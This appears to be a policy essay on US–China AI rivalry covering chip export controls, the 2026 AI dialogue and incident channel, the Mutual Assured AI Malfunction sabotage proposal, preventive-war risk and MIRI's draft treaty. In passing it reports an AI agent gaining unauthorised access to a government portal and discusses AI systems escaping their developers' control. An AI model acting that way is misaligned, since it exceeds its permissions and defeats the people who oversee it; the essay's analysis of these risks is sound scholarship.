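American officials now describe the aim of the controls much as China did in its complaint. The November rule says it will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced AI on American chips. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China takes this as proof that the controls are not meant for security. But if AI could decide who wins a future conflict, keeping a lead is a security interest, and perhaps the most important one. A WTO panel asked to separate security from keeping a lead would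 have to judge how far AI will shift power, which trade experts are badly placed to do.

It is unclear which state is rising. American officials fear that China will catch up and use AI to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks. Chinese officials have reason to fear that the American lead will grow until they can no longer bargain. Each government can therefore see itself as the declining state, which gives it a motive to act early.

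Export controls also do less damage than a war. Under Powell's condition for preventive war, the less a fight destroys, the smaller the shift in power that can cause it. The threshold was 25 percentage points for a war that destroys a fifth of what is at stake. For a trade conflict that destroys 2 percent, it is a little over 2 points. The comparison is loose, because a war in Powell's model settles the dispute and a round of export controls does not, but it suggests why governments that would never go to war over chips restrict their sale.

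In principle, both sides should prefer a bargain in which China gets chips for civilian use and promises not to use them for military purposes, while American companies get the revenue. The United States has little reason to rely on that promise, because the same general-purpose system can serve both purposes and outsiders cannot easily see how a laboratory uses it. The November rule exempts systems that recommend products and social media posts, which suggests that American officials will allow even large-scale use when they think they can distinguish it from training a powerful model.

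Renting out compute is easier to reverse than selling chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, whereas a seller cannot easily take back a chip. But even if the chips never leave American control, a concession on compute is only partly reversible, because the customer keeps any models it has already trained.

These considerations help explain why neither government had much to gain from a panel. A ruling for China would have required the United States to supply technology that strengthens its rival, and no promise about how China would use it could have offset that. Even a ruling for the United States would have treated its security decisions as open to panel review, a position it has always rejected.

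China also had reasons not to request a panel. A panel might have found the controls lawful, or read the security exception so narrowly that China could not use it either. China lost a WTO case over its rare-earth export quotas in 2014 and dropped the quotas the next year. Its new rare-earth controls are open to a similar challenge, and it would need a broad security exception to defend them. Leaving the complaint in consultations keeps the accusation on record without inviting a ruling that might be used against China. China has not explained why it stopped at consultations, so these motives are inferred from its interests.

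A working Appellate Body would not have removed the difficulty. When a state ignores a final WTO ruling, the winner may restrict trade in return, but only up to the value of the trade it has lost. That can be enough to secure compliance in a commercial dispute. In 2003 President Bush withdrew steel tariffs after losing a WTO case, when the European Union was about to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports. But the penalty does not rise with the power a state would give up by complying. If the United States values its lead at ten times the lost chip sales, it will accept the retaliation and keep the controls.

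### The case for law and domestic politics

A simpler explanation for the missing ruling is that the United States already resisted WTO review of its trade measures. It disabled the Appellate Body over disputes about import duties, years before it restricted AI chips. It also claimed that no panel could review its security measures when it was challenged by Norway and Switzerland, whose rise it had no reason to fear. So it would probably have rejected a ruling on chips even if AI had no effect on the balance of power.

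Domestic politics instead explains much of what happened. American policy has moved "in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster put it. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chips in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200, provided that American customers had enough supply and the chips passed testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A government steadily trying to prevent a dangerous power shift would be unlikely to change course so often.

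Congress has been just as changeable. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got the Gain AI Act, an export-control measure, removed from the defence bill. A year later lawmakers of both parties backed stricter bills after questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. The Business Times credits anger at Huang with moving the package forward, and the balance of power had not changed that week.

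This account convincingly explains why there is no ruling, but is less convincing on why the two governments have not negotiated a lasting deal on chips, which they could do without the WTO. The core controls have stayed in place through a change of president and party and two years of bargaining over almost everything else. The January 2026 exception allowed only older chips, which fits the idea that small concessions are safer than large ones.

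Domestic politics can also create a commitment problem. A president who relaxes controls by regulation can tighten them again the same way, so China has little reason to concede much in return. The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president to trade away a ban, but no bill now before Congress would make it equally hard to break a promise to supply chips. China has responded by investing heavily in its own chip industry, and the United States is trying to develop other sources of rare earths. If both succeed, each will have less to lose from ending the truce.

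## The US–China AI talks of 2026

While the chip dispute went on, the United States and China began to discuss the dangers of AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. These steps could make an accidental clash less likely, but they do not limit what either country may build, so they do not show whether either would keep a promise that reduced its power.

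### The September agreement

Officials from the two countries had held formal talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. By September 2026 each side had grown suspicious of calls for restraint. AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the American company Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and several industry leaders then called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed such fears as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese state media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

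Bessent concentrated on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two teams had already discussed AI, so that meeting is probably why both governments later referred to a "next" exchange.

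Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American account of the results. The Chinese State Council published its own version a day later, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the full list.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
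| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two passages match so closely that officials probably negotiated the wording. The governments' accounts of Trump's visit to Beijing in May had differed more. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared those accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, although both used the phrase "strategic stability".

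In September, the two governments differed mainly in what they called the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. On 29 September he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). The difference in terms has no practical effect on a dialogue, but a treaty that limited "super intelligence" would need a definition both governments accepted.

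China listed the AI agreement seventh of eight outcomes. It later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### The November announcements

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, Bessent announced that the two governments had established the dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said it should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. The governments were still setting up the direct channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. His reported remarks do not make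 clear whether officials had already held the exchange planned for that month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC about their agreement on military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a general could satisfy the third by approving a campaign that machines then carried out.

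Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention the pledge, but it does report that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. He had made the same general point in Washington, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The pledge therefore fits China's stated position, but China could easily deny or reinterpret a promise that only American officials have described. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails", which Xinhua's report also omits.

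There was a narrower precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend the idea to conventional forces, where it is harder to keep. No leader wants a software error to start a war, so each government has its own reason to keep humans in charge. But waiting for a person's approval slows an army down. If one side's automated weapons began winning battles because they reacted faster, the other side would be tempted to drop the requirement. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a person had really approved an attack.

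### What the agreements leave out

Neither government accepted a limit on AI capability. The dialogue exists to "exchange views", which does not require agreement, and the Shenzhen pledge concerns how armed forces use AI, not its capability. The two governments did not agree to limit compute either, though the United States imposed a limit on its own through the rule on overseas data centres that it announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

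The agreements provide for no inspections, so each government will decide for itself what to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union also had no inspectors, but it specified which incidents to report. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war.

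If one government accused the other of hiding an AI incident, no court, tribunal or commission would rule on the accusation. American officials seem to oppose creating such a body, rather than leaving the question for later. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

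The governments also did not agree on penalties. A government that believed the other had cheated could stop sending warnings or leave the talks, but it would then risk losing the other side's warnings.

### What an incident channel can do

AI systems already do things that nobody ordered. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. If an American AI agent similarly entered a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and help them stop the agent.

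Some people have compared the new channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which served a similar purpose in June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean, and American aircraft were heading for the area. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft were going to help the ship, so that the Soviets would not mistake the flights for intervention in the war between Israel and its neighbours.

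But a government that had ordered an intrusion could also call it an accident. As with claims about military strength, a message is informative only if an honest government would be more likely to send it than a dishonest one. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 60 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. They expect the United States to send a detailed warning after 90 percent of accidents but only 30 percent of deliberate attacks, because the details would help China stop the attack. A warning would then lower their estimate to about 33 percent. If they expected a warning equally often in both cases, their estimate would stay at 60 percent.

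With the same figures, hearing nothing raises the estimated chance that the incident was a deliberate attack to about 91 percent. That is dangerous if American officials are silent only because the company responsible has not noticed the incident or has not told them. A channel between governments therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own government.

A warning is useful only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A warning may also give away secrets, because a government that reports that a laboratory has lost control of an AI system reveals that the laboratory has a system able to escape. Both governments will therefore be tempted to report late or vaguely, especially about their most capable systems.

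Even a perfect channel for reporting accidents would not solve the commitment problem. If either the United States or China expected a new system to give it a large lead, it could report every accident honestly and still have reason to abandon a limit on training such systems.

The channel itself is easier to sustain, because both sides can keep benefiting from warnings even if one pulls ahead. But for the same reason, years of faithful reporting would be only weak evidence that either government would accept a real loss of power.

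### Whether the talks could lead to a treaty

Some analysts think the new arrangements could grow into something stronger. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September summit as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. A treaty would need officials who know each other, agreed terms and a tested way to share sensitive information. Regular talks can put these in place before a crisis makes them urgent.

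Others expect the competition to go on as before. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which she thought made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis of the May summit, likewise found that strategic competition "remains unchanged".

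The months since September fit this second view better. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators had predicted before the summit that Washington would tighten its controls anyway, and in November it did. In the interview where he described the military pledge, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Still, two months is too short to judge whether talks build trust. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

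The Cold War partly supports the hopeful view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, signed the agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971 and accepted the first limits on their long-range missiles in 1972. But the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles by then, and this may have mattered more than nine years of better communication. Both sides have less reason to break a limit later when neither expects to gain a large lead.

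Little suggests that either government thinks AI has reached that point. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Chinese commentators wrote that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If officials in each country share these views, each government expects to bargain from a stronger position later and, like the Truman administration in 1946, has little reason to accept limits now.

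## Deterrence by sabotage, and whether AI could shift power enough to cause war

The agreements that the United States and China reached in 2026 carry no penalties, and no court could make either country obey a ruling on frontier AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal that doesn't rely on a court. Each state threatens to disable any rival AI project that could let its owner dominate everyone else, and each decides for itself when to act. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. The case for such threats and the fear that states will break AI agreements both depend on the premise that AI could shift power quickly and decisively.

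### How the threat is meant to work

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states would want to sabotage each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A state with sole access to superintelligence could develop weapons faster than its rivals and might find a way around their nuclear deterrents. It could promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes, but Russia, for example, would not rely on such a promise from the United States. A rival that doesn't trust the promise can sabotage the project while it is still able to.

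The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large to close. A state that saw a rival heading for this would start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and then physically attack data centres. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, notes that the last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether milder measures are enough.

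Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from Mutual Assured Destruction, which its name recalls. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state attacks a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They see MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can build a more verifiable arrangement.

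The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, know roughly what would provoke an attack, and can stop a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja think the technology is vulnerable enough for now. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. They also want governments to discuss red lines, allow inspections, and avoid heavily fortifying their own projects, which would look like a bid for dominance.

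Limiting how much states fortify their AI projects creates its own commitment problem, because a state can promise to leave its data centres exposed and then start protecting them once it is ahead. Its rival would then have a reason to sabotage them before it lost the ability to, much as the European governments used snapback against Iran just before the mechanism expired. A project left open to sabotage by a rival government may also be easier for thieves to steal from.

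### Whether sabotage would work in time

MIRI objects that fully automated research is about the last point at which a rival could intervene, and that it has no clear starting point. AI can take over a laboratory's work gradually, so a state could approach the limit in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. An earlier limit would be hard to draw, because a model that improves at general programming also improves at AI research. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model much more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to follow all this. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same difficulty.

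Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This comparison seems too favourable to MAIM, because everyone can tell when a power grid has failed, but outsiders may not know how much of a laboratory's research its AI is doing.

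Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections before it can know when to carry out the threat.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. If a model is damaged, its developers can restore an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author, David Abecassis, has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

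Delay may not deter a state that hopes to win a very large prize. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100, trying costs 5, and giving up leaves the state with nothing. If sabotage only wastes the money spent, the state will try unless sabotage is at least 95 percent certain to stop the project. If the attacker also inflicts harm worth 45 whenever it stops the project, a 66 percent chance of stopping it is enough to deter the state. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on this kind of punishment, which is more likely than simple disruption to lead to war.

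Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting a project takes resources away from research, and a state that keeps fortifying its project despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. Their comparison with Iran only partly supports this argument. The strikes of June 2025 set back Iran's nuclear programme but did not settle the dispute, and a second attack followed. Unlike China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

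In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence stable, including a clear red line and reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation or even on the victim knowing who attacked. That answers the objection about retaliation, but a state that cannot tell who sabotaged it may blame the wrong rival.

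Rehman and colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments would be tempted to attack anyway, but a government that has prepared the means of sabotage and announced when it would use them is more ready to attack than one that has not, and its rivals will plan for that.

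MIRI would move the red line back to chip manufacturing or large concentrations of compute, which are easier to monitor, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Some draft treaties would go further and authorise attacks on violators in advance.

### Whether a lead in AI becomes a lead in power

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage, the paper's term for something close to a decisive strategic advantage. The state's military capability would have to jump, because rivals with their own projects could keep up with gradual improvement. The system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. The paper assumes both conditions for the sake of argument. The evidence so far is mainly about the speed of progress.

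AI capabilities are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that doubling rate, the length grows tenfold in a year, and a developer six months behind the leader can manage tasks only about a third as long.

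Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI had found in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so this single release added about four months' worth of progress. But six days later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's latest model had roughly caught up.

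Both of those companies are American. Chinese developers are slightly further back. Wildeford and Delaney describe the two countries as probably only months apart, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute this. In late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American systems. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so public scores may misstate the gap.

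Whether a lead of months matters depends on how fast technology advances during those months. If progress stays steady, the follower reaches the same level soon afterwards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. A six-month lead would then be worth about five years of progress at the old pace. That is a large lead, but the American atomic monopoly lasted four years and did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a faster case, in which the leader automates its research and reaches superintelligence before anyone else can follow.

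A lead on benchmarks is also not the same as a lead in military power. When Epoch AI's staff graded models on tasks from Epoch's own work, OpenAI's model scored 17 points below Anthropic's, although the two were nearly equal on the index. If models with similar benchmark scores can differ that much in office work, benchmarks are a poor guide to what an army could do with them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats building advanced AI and gaining military benefits from it as separate races.

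Fearon discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He uses the term to include superintelligence. He points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm does nothing until somebody builds the factories, trains the soldiers and settles thousands of small disputes about how to use it. These steps give rivals time to respond.

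Fearon's main argument is about nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won wars. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one, so even enormous economic growth would not let the country leading in AI conquer a nuclear rival.

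AI would change this only if it let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of things to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could test it beforehand. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would leave two intact on average, and would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all if each attack succeeded or failed independently. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find ways to deliver weapons that missile defences cannot stop. AI may help with some of this. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception, among other things.

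Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can set such limits on superintelligence. They suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They object that Fearon seems to discount the threat because it is hard to define, when something hard to imagine can still be likely. This criticism is fair against his doubts about superintelligence as a concept, but weaker against his argument about disarming strikes. That argument rests on the problems of untested hardware and countermeasures, and anyone predicting a decisive advantage has to answer it.

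Fearon accepts that AI could still help a state defeat an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI improves China's ability to hit American forces nearby. A modest shift in power of this kind could make an agreement about Taiwan or the South China Sea unreliable without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

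### How likely preventive war is

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rational states that do not cooperate will inevitably escalate, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models. The Cold War powers spent years developing their ideas about deterrence and learning to talk to each other, but Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, thinks governments may now have very little time because AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

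RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They also found that a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general.

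A leader attacking a laggard would reverse the usual picture, in which the laggard attacks. One possible reason for the leader to attack is that a state with a monopoly already knows what the technology can do, while a state without it would have to risk war based on a forecast. The United States did not attack its rivals while it alone had the atomic bomb, but an AI leader might be more willing to if it expected its systems to make the war short.

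Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI will cause a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The United States and China may not even be racing. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

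The same paper describes how the danger could grow if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. A government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues regard war as one of three dangers in a race, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of the AI.

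Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The case for racing depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military and that governments understand this. If so, rivals have good reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with a limited strike that they hope will not start a larger war. The racing state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. They also argue that a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would threaten its owner if it escaped control, and that whoever controlled it would gain so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

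They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Which dilemma applies depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a race between both is worth 4, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 7, a state should hold back when it is more than about 57 percent confident that its rival will too. If racing alone is worth 12, it should race however confident it is. RAND has also modeled the AGI race, as a trade-off between the benefits of arriving first and the dangers of going faster.

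Inspections can raise a state's confidence from 40 to 80 percent, but they cannot reduce the 12 to a 7. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence and survive an attack will still want to race. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspection, because they expect outsiders to distinguish a superintelligence project easily from civilian AI. MIRI points out that the same general improvements serve both purposes, which counts against this optimism. Laboratories already do their own research with the models they sell for programming.

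Much of this disagreement is about whether the leaders of nuclear powers will come to believe, before it is too late to act, that a rival's AI could overcome their deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that they will. Katzke and Futerman assume so to test the case for racing, while Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders will believe it yet. Fearon thinks the belief would be mistaken. The newsletter Import AI interprets the RAND study to mean that the risk of attack depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because persuading leaders to take superintelligence seriously could also give them a reason to attack.

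### When the size of the shift is unknown

Under Powell's condition for preventive war, no shift in power is large enough to justify a war that would destroy half of what is at stake. A deliberate nuclear war between great powers would probably destroy more than that, which supports the RAND view. But a state might expect sabotage to do very little damage, so the important question is how likely it is to escalate.

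Suppose a limited attack on data centres would destroy 2 percent of what is at stake, with a 10 percent chance of escalating into a war that destroys 90 percent. The expected loss is about 11 percent, and the attack makes sense if it prevents a rise of more than about 12 points in the rival's chance of winning. If the chance of escalation is 30 percent, the rise has to exceed about 40 points. These figures assume that the attack prevents the rise permanently. If it only delayed the rise, the expected rise would have to be larger to justify the attack.

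A government can think a decisive strategic advantage unlikely and still attack to prevent one. Suppose the attacker sees a one in five chance that the rival's AI project will raise the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 90 percent, and otherwise expects no change. The expected increase is 16 percentage points, enough to justify an attack when the risk of escalation is 10 percent but not when it is 30 percent. If it attacks, then in four cases out of five it will have started a conflict over a project that would not have changed the balance of power.

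The two sides may also estimate the shift differently. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. If the leading state sees only a 5 percent chance of the same jump, it expects a shift of 4 points and has little reason to offer concessions. Its rival, which expects a shift of 16 points, may attack. In 1946, American leaders made a similar mistake about their atomic monopoly.

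Better information would bring the estimates closer together, but that would not always favour peace. Evidence that AI research was slowing would reassure the follower, but proof that a recursion had begun could convince both sides that the larger estimate was right. MIRI argues that some leaders who remain uncertain will avoid gambling on unknown risks, while others will assume the worst about their rivals and act first.

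States can also reduce the shift in power itself. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that worries about a rival's AI can hide its weapons better and protect its communications, so that it has less to fear from falling behind. He warns that this may set off a costly and dangerous arms race of its own, but this approach does not require anyone to trust a promise or attack a data centre. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for a wide range of outcomes instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing MAIM's threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A state can build resilience alone, but restraint and assurance depend on what the leading state is willing to do.

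## Draft AI treaties: who would rule, and what would follow

MIRI doubts that sabotage alone could hold back an AI race, and in November 2025 it published a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles, including a dispute procedure and a clause that lets members attack violators. The United States and China would make nearly all the decisions. The procedure could work well against smaller countries, but if the United States or China broke the treaty, that country could block the inspection, the verdict and the penalty.

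### A training limit with two governments in charge

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform while a model learns. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about three times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

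A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without these two countries, and that the treaty can adapt faster if few governments have to approve a change.

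*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a different council. Its 15 members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that all the parties elect for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote and no veto, so a majority could order an inspection in the United States or China, or find either in breach. Amendments would need every party's agreement. Great powers would be less willing to join a council that could rule against them, much as Soviet officials in 1946 feared a body with an American majority.

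### From complaint to order

Any party to MIRI's draft could complain about another party by notifying that party, the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the accuser could ask the Council to rule, and could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

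The Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. The accused would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and during that time officials from other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to accept the members of the inspection team. No country would have to allow more than 20 such inspections a year.

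If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, restrict the country's AI activities or make it give up AI hardware. It could also call for sanctions or recommend that members take "Protective Actions", which may include force.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It could be neutral between India and Brazil, but in a dispute between the United States and China it would consist of the two parties. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain. For the two countries that matter most, the procedure is therefore a negotiation with deadlines and no third-party ruling.

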